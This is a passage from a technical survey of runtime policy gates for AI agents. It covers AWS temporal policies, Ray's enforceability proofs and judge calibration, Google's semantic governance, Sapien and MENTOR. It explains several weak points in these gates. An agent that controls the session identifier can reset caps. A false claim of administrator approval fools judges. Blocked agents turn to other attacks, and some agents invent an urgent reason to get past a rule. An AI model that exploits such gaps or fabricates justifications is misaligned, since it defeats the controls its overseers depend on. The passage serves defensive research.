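A company can make approvals single-use by rewriting R1's condition with "since within" to require that no payment of the invoice has succeeded since its last approval. In the notation of the earlier sections, this is ¬paid(i) S approve(i), with a 24-hour limit on the age of the approval.

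The choice between `request` and `response` matters when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ describes three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up responses allows all three, because none has finished when the gateway checks them, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. By the same reasoning, two payments in quick succession could both use a single-use approval, because the first has no response yet when the gateway checks the second. AWS advises developers to wait for each response before making a call that depends on it.

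Developers can also combine rules incorrectly. A request needs only one applicable `permit`, while any applicable `forbid` blocks it. R2 above is a `forbid` because, if it were a second `permit`, any payment under the cap would go through without approval. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a walkthrough for a hypothetical banking agent, makes this mistake. It writes five restrictions on trades as separate permits, so a recent price quote is enough to authorize a trade that exceeds the spending cap. Another of its rules is meant to stop trading after 15 minutes without contact from an adviser, but as printed it permits trading only when there has been no such contact. According to InfoQ, the automated reasoning tools for Cedar rules don't support temporal conditions, so they can't help find such mistakes.

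### What a session remembers

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition can look back at most 24 hours, a policy can contain at most three temporal operators, and an engine can hold at most 25 temporal policies. The history covers only one session, and the calling application supplies the identifier that defines the session.

A short history makes R1 stricter and R2 weaker. Under R1, the gateway denies a payment if its approval is more than a day old or belongs to another session. The assistant then has to ask again, but no unapproved payment goes through. Under R2, the total returns to zero when the application starts a new session, so the assistant can spend the full cap again. AWS warns that such limits can't stop a determined caller who controls the session identifier.

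The guarantee for R2 therefore depends on who creates the identifier. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* suggests using a stable identifier for each user when a limit should apply across conversations. When AWS's own services pass a request along, a signed token carries the identifier, and the agent's code can't change it. But if the agent can call the gateway directly with an identifier of its own, it can restart the count. Adding or updating a temporal policy also ends all open sessions, which restarts the counts.

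The same problem affects rules about confidential data. In one of AWS's examples, a healthcare agent is barred from calling external services after reading patient data. If the application starts a new session while the data is still in the model's prompt, the gateway has no record of the read and allows the call.

The three languages handle the office assistant's rules as follows:

| Rule | AgentLTL | ContrAgent | Dogwood on AWS |
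|---|---|---|---|
| R1, approval before payment | needs a custom function to match invoices | needs a stored value to match invoices | direct, for approvals from the same session and the last 24 hours |
| R2, daily cap | needs a custom function for the sum | needs an added counter for the sum | direct, but only within one session |
| R3, nothing sent after revocation | the revocation must appear in the trace as a tool call | direct, as a test of the user's permissions | lapses after 24 hours or in a new session |
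| R4, receipt after payment | checked only at the end | reminder at the end, then FAIL | not available |

For R3 on AWS, an ordinary Cedar rule is safer than a temporal one. It can deny requests from a group of blocked users, and because that group exists outside the session, the restriction doesn't expire with the history.

AWS lists rules about what must eventually happen as a planned feature. Until then, a company could use the condition ¬receipt S pay to forbid any payment while the previous one has no receipt. The assistant would then have to write each receipt before paying again, but it could still end the session without writing a receipt for the last payment.

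## Which policies a gate can enforce when actions cannot be undone, 2026

Ray proves that no gate can enforce R4 if it must decide on each action immediately and can neither delay nor undo it, so a richer rule language would not close the gap that the AWS condition leaves in R4. The proof follows from a general theorem about which policies such gates can enforce. Ray also examines rules like R5, whose predicates depend on a judge that makes mistakes.

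### A decision before each action

Ray's model has infinitely many actions because actions carry data. For example, pay(17, €400) and pay(17, €401) are different actions. When the gate blocks a proposed action, it instead executes the action "do nothing", which has no effect. The gate cannot undo anything it executes. To make its decision, it can use the history of executed actions, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed list of predicates.

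The gate's memory is a register automaton, which has a finite set of states, registers that store data such as an invoice number or a running total, and a set of tests on those data. This memory limits which rules the gate can enforce. For example, a gate that has five registers and can only test invoice numbers for equality cannot store a sixth approval. To enforce R1 for any number of invoices, the gate needs a memory that can add an entry for each new invoice.

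A prefix is *good* if some continuation of it complies with the policy. By Ray's theorem, for any policy that at least one trace satisfies, a sound and transparent gate exists if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The policy is a safety property.
2. The gate's kind of memory can recognise the good prefixes.

If both hold, the gate can run the recogniser on the executed actions. When the agent proposes an action, the gate computes the recogniser's next state. If the extended prefix is still good, the gate executes the action. Otherwise it blocks the action and leaves the state unchanged. This gate is sound because every prefix of the executed trace is good, and a trace that violates a safety property has at least one prefix that isn't. It is transparent because every prefix of a compliant stream is good, so the gate blocks none of its actions.

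The other direction of the proof assumes a sound and transparent gate and derives both conditions. The policy has to be a safety property for the same reason as with enforcers that may not delay actions. If the assistant pays an invoice and then sends emails forever, a receipt could still follow after any step, so a transparent gate has to let every step through. The executed stream then violates R4.

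For the condition on memory, the gate itself can serve as the recogniser. It reads a finite sequence of proposals and rejects the sequence at the first action it refuses. A good sequence has a compliant continuation, so transparency ensures that the gate lets all of it through. Any other sequence stops being good at some action. The gate lets through everything before that action, and soundness requires it to refuse that action. The gate therefore accepts exactly the good prefixes.

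Randomizing the gate's decisions does not help, because a transparent gate would still have to allow each step of the violating stream with probability one, and the whole stream would therefore execute with probability one.

If the gate may be any program, the second condition requires only that a program can decide which prefixes are good. This is close to Basin, Jugé and colleagues' theorem about halting monitors. But Ray's model contains only actions that the gate can refuse, so rules involving clock ticks or other events outside the gate's control still have to meet the further condition in that theorem.

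### Replacement actions

Ray proves that gates enforce strictly fewer policies than edit automata, which can hold a payment back. The proof uses a rule of the same form as R4, which requires a confirmation after every payment. Letting the gate replace a payment does not help it enforce this rule. If the assistant proposes a payment and then its confirmation, the stream complies, so a transparent gate has to execute the payment. Substituting something different would break transparency, and an equivalent payment would be just as irreversible.

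When a gate can already enforce a rule, replacing a forbidden action can be less disruptive than blocking it. For example, the gate might save a payment over the cap as a draft. Ray also counts referring an action to a person as replacement, assuming that the person always returns a safe action.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) automatically searches for replacements for refused tool calls. Its gate checks calls against rules written in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant. After a refusal, the search tries a list of small changes to the call's arguments and returns one only with a proof that the policy permits it. For example, if an account has spent 60 of its 100-unit budget, a payment of 70 could be reduced to 40, provided that the task allows a smaller amount. In a replay of refusals from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the search found a permitted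 change for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by argument values, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the sessions had ended, so no agent received the changes.

### Checking a policy before using it

A gate can enforce a rule perfectly even if the rule is useless. For example, a rule with a misspelled tool name never blocks anything. Ray proves that no program can warn policy authors about all such rules if rules may use two counters that can increase, decrease and be tested for zero.

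The proof uses a simple kind of computer called a two-counter machine. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts 1 if it isn't, or halts. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will halt. Ray turns a machine into a policy with two actions, *tick* and *safe*. Each *tick* makes the gate carry out one instruction in its memory, and reaching the halt instruction violates the policy. The action *safe* ends the simulation and permits everything afterwards. The policy therefore forbids some sequence of actions if and only if the machine halts. A gate can easily enforce this policy because it carries out only one instruction per action, but no program can predict for every such policy whether the gate will ever have to block an action.

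The check becomes decidable if the policy uses only three kinds of memory:

- a fixed number of registers that are only compared for equality, for example to test whether the person requesting access is the one who logged in
- a separate record for each key, such as an invoice or a recipient, with its own counters
- a fixed number of shared counters

Counters may also never go down, and the gate may compare a counter only with a constant. If it could compare two counters, the difference between them could serve as a counter that rises and falls.

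These restrictions reduce the problem to a finite search. With a cap of €1,000 and payments in whole euros, all totals above €1,000 are equivalent, so the search needs only 1,002 values per counter. If each recipient has a separate cap, the records do not affect one another, so the search only has to look for a violation with a single recipient. The search needs memory polynomial in the length of the policy, although it may take exponential time.

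R1 to R3 fit these restrictions. R1 needs a record of whether each invoice has approval, and R3 needs a single flag. R2 needs one total per day. If a trusted clock attaches the date to each payment, the date can serve as the key, so each day gets a new total and no total is reset. A cap that subtracts refunded or failed payments from the total does not fit the restrictions, because its counter can go down. The gate can still enforce such a cap, but Ray's method cannot analyse it in advance.

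### Missed violations and false blocks

The theorem takes the answers to predicates as given, but for R5 a judge has to decide whether a message contains confidential content. In Ray's setup, the judge gives each proposal a risk score, and the gate blocks proposals whose score reaches a threshold. A *miss* is a violation that the gate lets through, and a *false block* is a compliant action that it refuses.

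Suppose a judge sorts messages into three groups:

| Score | Share of leaks | Share of harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 2% |
| Medium | 15% | 13% |
| Low | 5% | 85% |

A gate that blocks only high-scoring messages misses 20% of leaks and blocks 2% of harmless messages. If it also blocks medium-scoring messages, it misses 5% of leaks and blocks 15% of harmless messages. It can achieve rates in between by blocking only some medium-scoring messages at random. For example, if it blocks two out of three, it misses 10% of leaks and blocks about 11% of harmless messages. To miss no leaks, it would have to block every message.

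The best rule based on these scores ranks the groups by the ratio of the two shares, which is 40 for high scores, about 1.2 for medium ones and 0.06 for low ones. It then blocks from the top until the miss rate is acceptable. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule based on these scores has a lower false-block rate at the same miss rate. Varying the acceptable miss rate gives a curve that shows the lowest false-block rate possible with this judge at each miss rate. A judge with more information, such as the source of an instruction, allows a curve that is at least as good, but only if the gate uses the information optimally. With a fixed prompt, extra context can make the scores worse.

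When violations are rare, most of the messages a gate blocks are harmless. If one message in 1,000 contains a leak, a gate that blocks high and medium scores refuses about 150 harmless messages. The gate can also miss leaks when an agent keeps trying. If the agent makes ten attempts and the judge misses each one independently with probability 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

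### What calibration guarantees

A company can choose the threshold from examples of known violations. Suppose it wants at most a fraction δ of sessions to include a missed violation, and a session has at most H steps. Ray uses a standard technique called conformal calibration:

1. Collect n violations, have the judge score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Compute (n + 1) × δ / H and round down to a whole number k.
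3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold. If k is 0, block everything.

If a new violation resembles the collected ones, it is equally likely to fall at any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It scores below the threshold in at most k of those places, so the gate misses it with probability at most δ/H. A session has at most H steps, so the probability of any miss in the session is at most δ.

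For δ = 5% and sessions of ten steps, k is 0 unless the company has at least 199 examples. With fewer, the gate blocks everything, which meets the guarantee but makes the agent useless. The company can avoid dividing by H by calibrating on whole sessions, using the lowest score of any violation in each one. Then 19 sessions are enough for a threshold above the minimum. But this requires new sessions as a whole to resemble the recorded ones, a stronger assumption than resemblance between single violations.

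The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses more violations. It also fails if attackers write violations unlike those in the set. If an attacker can raise the miss rate at each step by at most η, whatever the threshold, the bound for the session rises from δ to δ + Hη. A company that knew η could compensate with a stricter threshold, but testing particular attacks gives only a lower bound on η.

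### Tests of 23 judges

Ray tested 23 language models and dedicated safety classifiers as judges on text from AgentDojo, using 97 user tasks as compliant examples and 35 attackers' goals as violations. The probability that a judge scored a random violation higher than a random user task ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, compared with 0.5 for chance. Larger models were not consistently better. Ray found no judge that was clearly better than Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model that scored 0.81.

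When Ray calibrated the judges for a miss rate of 5% on single proposals, all 23 gates blocked everything, because each calibration could use only half of the 35 violations. With a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of user tasks. With a target of 20%, it missed 14%, but the uncertainty range extended to 26%, so the test couldn't confirm that it met the target. On 60 hand-labelled tool calls, which were easier to tell apart, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters had a false-block rate of only 3% with a target of 10%.

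The AgentDojo test was harder than a real gate's task in one respect, because the judges received only the text of an instruction and not its source. The same request to transfer money can be legitimate if it comes from the user and an attack if it comes from an email. In a further test, Ray gave three Qwen2.5 judges 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same tool call and the same text, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised case a higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 and gave equal scores in the rest, and the smallest judge never distinguished the two.

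Tracking where information came from can also lead a guard to wrong decisions. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied guards that measure how strongly outside text has influenced a tool call. An agent asked to pay Alice may have to look up her account number, and the result then has to influence the payment. In all 24 test cases, moving such a detail from the user's request to a tool result made the same authorised action look more like an attack. One guard, AttriGuard, blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

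Ray also added a short claim of administrator approval to all 35 violations to test how easily wording can deceive a judge. At a fixed threshold, the claim raised the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points, with Gemma-2-9B's rising from 23% to 80%. For the other three, including two Claude models, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

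Error rates measured on old logs describe what the agent proposed without a gate. Ray gives an example of two agents that produce the same logs without a gate but respond differently to a refusal. Each session has two steps, and the judge's score carries no information. For both agents, the first proposal is a violation in 10% of sessions, and the second always complies if the first was allowed. After a refusal, agent A makes a compliant proposal, but agent B proposes a violation half the time.

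To prevent every violation, a gate must block each agent's first proposal, even though that proposal is compliant in 90% of sessions. It can then allow agent A's second proposal but must also block agent B's. It therefore refuses an average of 0.9 compliant proposals per session with agent A and 1.4 with agent B, a difference that no analysis of the ungated logs could reveal.

A gate can do better if its designers know how the agent reacts. In another of Ray's models, 40% of first proposals get a high score and 60% a low one, and these are violations with probability 80% and 20%. If the gate blocks the first proposal, the agent makes a second one, which always gets a low score. It is a violation with probability 60% if the first score was high, but only 2% if it was low. At most 5% of sessions may contain an executed violation. The lowest achievable numbers of compliant proposals blocked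 per session are:

| What the gate uses | Compliant proposals blocked |
|---|---|
| The current score | 1.14 |
| The current score and the step number | 0.86 |
| The whole history | 0.55 |

The history helps because a harmless-looking proposal is much more suspicious after the gate has refused a high-scoring one. But the calculation requires a model of how the agent reacts, and a new language model may react differently.

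Ray then ran a Qwen2.5 agent with 7 billion parameters through 949 AgentDojo sessions in each of three settings, with hidden instructions in the data it read:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The first judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, this judge reduced task completion from 26% to 16%. The second judge's reduction in attacks could be due to chance. In a smaller version of this experiment, Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in the test on AgentDojo text, did not clearly reduce attacks at any of three thresholds.

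Ray reran 389 of the sessions to compare them one by one. With the first judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the second, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate as proof that blocking can steer an agent into a different attack. Some of them may be due to ordinary variation between runs, because 45 attacks on the ungated agent succeeded in these tasks the first time and 38 the second.

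Sankar and colleagues tested more directly how agents react to refusals. They ran five Qwen models on τ²-bench and compared a bare refusal with one that named the violated rule and gave a hint. With bare refusals, one small model made 271 blocked calls for only 141 different actions. Across all five models, the hints reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. With hints, agents later met the missing requirement and correctly carried out 9.1% of refused actions, up from 5.5%. Task success was 72.7% without a gate, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with hints, though the difference between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance. *MENTOR* (2026) also reports that agents without guidance repeat blocked calls or try other forbidden ones until they run out of attempts.

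### Google's semantic governance policies

In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* described a commercial gate of this kind that Google offered as a preview. A company writes its rules in plain English, and a language model checks every proposed tool call against them. According to Google Cloud, the model receives the user's request, the conversation, the rules, the list of tools and the proposed call, and checks whether the call matches the request and complies with the rules. If either check fails, the gate replaces the call with a refusal that includes a reason.

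In Google's example, a finance agent may send quarterly results only to company addresses until the official announcement, a rule much like R5. The gate allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. It also blocks the agent from deleting drafts on instructions hidden in a document, because the user never asked for that.

The judge can also apply rules about order, but it does so by reading the conversation. In another of Google Cloud's examples, a rule requires a manager's approval before a marketing campaign starts. The gate blocks the campaign at first, then allows it once the user writes that a manager has approved the budget. Under R1, a gate that works this way would let anyone who can write to the assistant get an invoice paid by claiming to have approval. The gate that Sankar and colleagues built accepts a confirmation only from a trusted source,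 ties it to one exact action, and lets the agent use it only once.

A judge can also lose track of past events that a few bits of memory would record reliably. *MENTOR* describes a guard whose only memory was a language model. In one run, the guard correctly blocked an agent from installing software until the agent had scanned it for vulnerabilities. In another run of the same test, the guard overlooked that the agent had already archived the scan report and kept blocking the agent from finishing.

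Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warns in the Help Net Security report that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, and recommends trying the rules in dry-run mode first. In this mode, the gate logs its verdicts but allows every call, according to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*. The log helps a company find badly written rules and obvious false blocks. But it covers only sessions in which the gate blocked nothing, so by Ray's argument it can't show what the agent would do after a refusal. The company would also have to test the agent with blocking switched on.

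Sehrawat also advises companies to use the policies alongside other controls, and Google Cloud says access permissions, rate limits and network security are still essential. Google combines the two approaches in its Gemini assistant. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that no detector catches every hidden instruction, so fixed rules outside the model restrict which web addresses the assistant can open or send information to.

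Ray recommends the same division for the office assistant, with an exact gate for every rule that a program can check and a judge only for rules about meaning. In Ray's example, an attacker adds a claim of prior approval to an email that contains personal data, and the email gets past the judge. The claim has no effect on the spending cap or the ban on sending after revocation, because neither rule depends on the judge.

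## Policies written for each task, and duties the agent must complete, 2026

Fixed prohibitions leave two gaps. First, whether an action is right often depends on the request. Sending money is correct if the user asked for a refund, but theft if the user asked for an inbox summary. Second, an agent may break no rule and still never finish its work because a gate keeps refusing its calls. Two systems from October 2026 address these gaps. Sapien writes a new policy for every request, and MENTOR tracks what the agent still has to do.

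### A policy for one request

In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the policy before the agent starts. This model receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, so instructions hidden in emails, web pages or tool results cannot reach it. The method assumes that this model translates the request faithfully, but it assumes nothing about the agent, which an attacker may control completely.

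A Sapien policy is a regular expression over tool calls. A dot means "then", a plus sign means "or", a star means "any number of times", and two vertical bars join subtasks whose steps may interleave. Writing `@x` after a call stores the call's arguments and result in the variable `x`. Later parts of the policy can use `x` in predicates, which are Python functions that the model writes along with the expression.

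The paper's main example is the request to refund the person who sent the user money last week. Tiffany and colleagues describe the policy in words, and in their notation it would look roughly like this:

```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sent_money_last_week),
           amount=PREDICATE(received_last_week))
```

A plain list of permitted tools would have to allow both tools for the whole task, so a hijacked agent could send any sum to anyone. Nobody can fix the recipient in advance, because the name is unknown until the agent has read the transaction history.

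Sapien turns the expression into an automaton with three states: the start, "history read" and "refund sent". During the run it keeps the current state together with the stored variables, a pair that the paper calls a configuration. Suppose the history shows that Ana sent €50 on Tuesday:

| Proposed call | Verdict | Configuration afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| send €50 to Ana | refused, no arrow for a payment | start, nothing stored |
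| list transactions | allowed | history read, Ana's €50 stored |
| send €50 to Eve | refused, Eve sent nothing | unchanged |
| send €50 to Ana | allowed | refund sent |
| send €50 to Ana | refused, no arrow for another payment | unchanged |

The first and fourth calls are identical. The fourth goes through because the agent has read the history in between.

In the printed grammar, each predicate tests a single argument, so if Ana sent €50 last week and Ben sent €80, the policy above would also let the agent send €80 to Ana. The request is ambiguous in that case anyway, and Sapien permits every action that fits at least one reading of a vague request.

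A call can also fit two places in a policy. In another example, the agent must forward an invoice from the company Acme and answer a question from Bob, and each subtask starts with a search of the inbox. After two searches, Sapien keeps two configurations, one for each way of assigning the searches to the subtasks. When the agent forwards an email, only one configuration has Acme's invoice in the right place, so Sapien drops the other. The agent can therefore work in any order without stating which subtask a step belongs to.

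Sapien doesn't check the request itself. If an employee asks the office assistant to pay an invoice that nobody has approved, a policy written from that request permits the payment. R1 and R2 therefore still need a permanent gate, and a payment should go ahead only if both that gate and the task's policy allow it.

### Parts filled in later, and questions for a judge

Some requests don't reveal what the agent will have to do. If the user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list" and gives a web address, the initial policy permits one call, to fetch that page, and then leaves a hole to be filled in later. After the agent fetches the page, Sapien passes the page's text to the policy writer as a new instruction and puts the resulting policy into the hole. If the list asks for the Acme invoice to go to accounting, the new part permits the agent to forward one email from Acme to the accounting address.

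This lets outside text reach the policy writer, which Sapien otherwise prevents. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the task to the page, as if its text were part of the request. An attacker who can edit the list could simply add a task to it. The argument holds for a private list but is less convincing for a request such as "follow the instructions in this notice" when a stranger wrote the notice.

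When code cannot test a condition, a predicate can send a yes-or-no question to a judge. If the user wants the agent to email Alice a summary of a document, the judge receives the document and the proposed email and decides whether the email is a faithful summary. The judge doesn't see the rest of the trace, so an attacker has fewer places to hide instructions. Even if an attacker fools the judge, the agent can send only one email, and only to Alice.

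### Task success and the worst case

Tiffany and colleagues ran Sapien with two Gemini and two Claude models on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools from 32 applications. They compared Sapien with no policy and with a list of permitted tools that a model wrote for each task.

| Test | Tasks completed with Sapien | Attacks ruled out by tool list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
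|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 97 tasks, four models | 1 to 5 fewer than with no policy | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 108 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | within 4% of no policy | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 43 of 80 runs, against 45 with no policy | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Each attack pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, which gives 949 attacks for AgentDojo and 212 for the full Toolathlon. An attack counts as ruled out if the policy permits no sequence of calls that reaches the goal. The test assumes that the agent may propose any call, that every judge approves, and that a hole filled from text the attacker could influence permits every call. It therefore relies only on the original policy and on holes filled from text the attacker could not influence.

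The researchers settled each case in up to four steps. If the policy forbids a tool that the attack needs, the attack fails. If the policy permits the benchmark's own attack sequence, which only AgentDojo supplies, the attack succeeds. For other cases, a Gemini model with access to the policy searched for a working sequence, and the researchers judged by hand whatever remained. The "ruled out" results therefore rest partly on human judgement after a failed search, which is weaker than a proof.

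These rates cannot be compared with the attack success rates in earlier tests, such as the 1.0% for Progent, because many attacks in those tests fail when the model ignores the hidden instruction. Here the model does not resist, so an agent without a policy scores 0% by definition.

More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on meaning, usually the content of a file or message that the agent was supposed to write anyway. In Toolathlon, another 16% succeeded because the policy was looser than necessary, for example because it restricted the agent to a folder but not to a specific file.

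The policy writer also guesses wrong about data it hasn't seen. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", which the user had written, but the database had "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, the agent got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, it usually had no other way to do the task, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Writing policies also takes time. Depending on the model, an average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds without a policy.

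Permanent rules are sometimes safer than rules written from the request. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran Progent's automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Of the 16 attacks that still succeeded, 12 came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. Rules based on the request could not specify the recipient, so they allowed payments to the attacker's account. Their own system, NOMOS, compiles rules from a written policy. One of its rules limited payments to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. This rule stopped all of these attacks, but it also blocked the genuine payment in one of the two tasks because the correct account appeared only in the bill. Sapien could require the recipient to match the bill's contents, but that doesn't help if the attacker has added text to the bill.

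### Keeping track of duties

*MENTOR* starts from a procedural manual, such as a company's travel rules, and builds one gate for all tasks under that manual. In its running example, the manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and economy is full. The user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. For this route, the rules become:

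- **Distance check:** ¬(train ∨ flight) W checked
- **Short routes:** G (short → G ¬flight)
- **Duty to book:** F (train_ok ∨ flight_ok)
- **Business class:** class = business → (urgent ∧ economy_full)

The operator W, "weak until", forbids bookings until the distance check but doesn't require the check to happen. The symbols ending in "ok" stand for bookings that the tool has confirmed, so a failed attempt doesn't fulfil the duty. The last line is a constraint on the arguments of a call, not a temporal formula. MENTOR keeps a separate record for each route, as R1 needs a separate record for each invoice.

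MENTOR computes a safety game from the temporal formulas, like those used for shields but extended with duties. At each position in the game, it marks the calls that would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and the calls that would help fulfil an open duty. A solver checks the calls' arguments separately and looks for permitted values if the proposed ones fail.

| Proposed call | Verdict | Advice to the agent |
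|---|---|---|
| book a train | blocked | check the distance first |
| book a flight | blocked | check the distance first |
| check the distance | allowed, result 700 km | a booking is still due |
| book business class | blocked | book economy instead |
| book economy class | allowed and confirmed | none |
| done | allowed | none |

The call "done" ends the session. MENTOR would have blocked it at any point before the booking was confirmed. MENTOR lets through harmless calls that don't advance the booking, and adds a reminder to their results.

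The advice matters because many agents don't find the permitted route on their own. In a similar test task, AgentSpec blocked business class in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and the agent booked no flight in 5 runs. Agents without a gate often invented an urgent reason.

### What refusing "done" achieves

On a finite trace, "eventually" means before the session ends. The "done" call marks the end of the session, and MENTOR can block it, much as Safety Chip kept its robot from stopping early.

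When the agent proposes "done", the duty to book becomes a question about the past, namely whether a booking has succeeded. The gate can enforce G (done → once booked), which has the same form as R1. The equivalent of R4, for every invoice i, is

G (done → ¬(¬receipt(i) S pay(i))).

The assistant may not declare itself finished while any payment lacks a receipt. This is a safety property, and the gate can refuse the call that would violate it.

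The new rule is also weaker than R4. The assistant in Ray's proof pays an invoice and then sends emails forever. It never proposes "done", so it never breaks the new rule. Refusing "done" only keeps the session open. The agent may then repeat the refused call or look things up until its budget runs out. If the booking system is down, no call can fulfil the duty.

MENTOR therefore stops refusing "done" after a preset number of calls. In the tests on MANTRA, one of its three benchmarks, the limit was 25 calls and the agent could make at most 40, so an agent that kept going could finish without completing the duty. If the manual allows an alternative, such as handing a failed booking to a person, the formula has to include it, as in F (booked ∨ handed_over). Otherwise the gate enforces a duty that the manual would have waived.

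For open-weight models, MENTOR can intervene more strongly by changing token probabilities while the model writes a tool call. It sets the probability of tokens that lead only to forbidden tools to zero and raises the probability of tokens that lead to a useful one. The increase grows with every step in which the model doesn't make the useful call. With the settings in the tests, a single boosted token has a probability of at least 0.5b / (1 + 0.5b), where b counts these steps, which gives one third at b = 1 and five sixths at b = 10. Like Agent-C's sampling, this requires access to the model's probabilities. It also has no effect while the model writes ordinary text, and it can't make a booking succeed.

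### Eight domains

The MANTRA benchmark comes from the same four researchers as MENTOR and covers four domains. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B completed a task and followed the manual:

| Domain | No gate | DynaGuard | Progent | AgentSpec | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 34% | 66% | 71% | 80% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 48% | 47% | 45% | 54% | 78% |
| Retail | 31% | 31% | 33% | 47% | 53% |
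| Airline | 46% | 37% | 45% | 51% | 75% |

AgentSpec's rules came from the same translation process as MENTOR's, so who wrote the rules explains less of the difference between the last two columns than it does in most such comparisons. The gains were smaller for stronger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 67% on airline tasks with and without MENTOR, and Qwen3.6, a larger open-weight model, scored higher with AgentSpec (84%) than with MENTOR (79%) in the operations domain.

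With Qwen3-8B, the share of AgentOrca tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 37% to 80% in banking and from 23% to 92% in healthcare.

The last two domains came from SOP-Bench, a different benchmark from the SOPBench in the ContrAgent tests. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 29% to 61% on patient intake and from 46% to 63% on customer service. However, the benchmark's scorer doesn't check the arguments of tool calls. In patient intake, 68% of the unguarded model's "successful" runs registered a patient with details that contradicted the agent's own lookups, compared with none of the successful runs with MENTOR's text advice.

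Text advice works only if the agent follows it, and Llama 3.1, the weakest of the models, often repeated blocked calls. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, the share of tasks it completed in all five runs was 9% with text advice alone and 42% when MENTOR also adjusted its token probabilities.

MENTOR's rules also depend on facts that a language model extracts. Before the first call, this model turns the user's request into a structured record, such as "Toronto, Chicago, business, not urgent", and it later does the same for tool results written in prose. With GPT-4.1 extracting the facts, Qwen3-8B completed 80% of Sneaky Sasquatch tasks in all three runs of another test. It completed between 2% and 7% with open-weight models that had no special training for extraction, and 68% with a small model trained on GPT-4.1's answers.

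### Whether the rule matches what its author meant

A gate enforces a rule as written, and people often write a rule that differs from what they meant. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked students and researchers to translate English sentences into LTL. Students got 47% of the translations wrong in each of two rounds, and researchers got 28% wrong. The most common mistake was to leave out "always", which LTL writes as G. Without G, R1 becomes pay → once approve, which restricts only the first action of the session.

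Asking a colleague to read the formula back catches only some mistakes. The researchers got 15% of their answers wrong when explaining formulas in English. Many students also misread "until" as the weaker version that MENTOR uses. Formulas over finite traces, which suit agent sessions better, are no easier to get right. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed attendees of a research symposium on the subject and found that about a third of the formulas the attendees wrote were wrong.

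Language models make similar mistakes. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 requirements to six models released in 2025. The models' first attempts were correct between 63% and 83% of the time, and current models probably do better. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, e and h. A typical wrong answer was

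G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X override),

where a means that automatic control is active. The formula permits the override when neither condition holds. But if e or h holds, the left side is false, so the whole implication is true whether or not anyone uses the override. The exception has no effect.

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, found the same mistake in an airline's cancellation policy. Their gate passes each call to the solver Z3 and allows the call if some assignment of the unknown values satisfies all the rules. One automatically translated rule was, in effect, "booked within 24 hours → cancellation allowed". For a booking made last week, the condition is false, so Z3 can set "cancellation allowed" to true without breaking any rule, and the gate lets the cancellation through. The rule also has to forbid cancellation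 when none of the permitted reasons applies, which people leave unsaid because other people understand it.

Winston and colleagues tried four ways of translating the policy. They first asked a model to write solver code directly, but the code didn't run. When they let the model repair its errors, the code ran but omitted many rules. A commercial tool from AWS covered about 95% of the policy, according to a language model that graded it, but it produced the faulty cancellation rule. Finally, they corrected that tool's output by hand, partly by running the benchmark and looking for rules that were too permissive.

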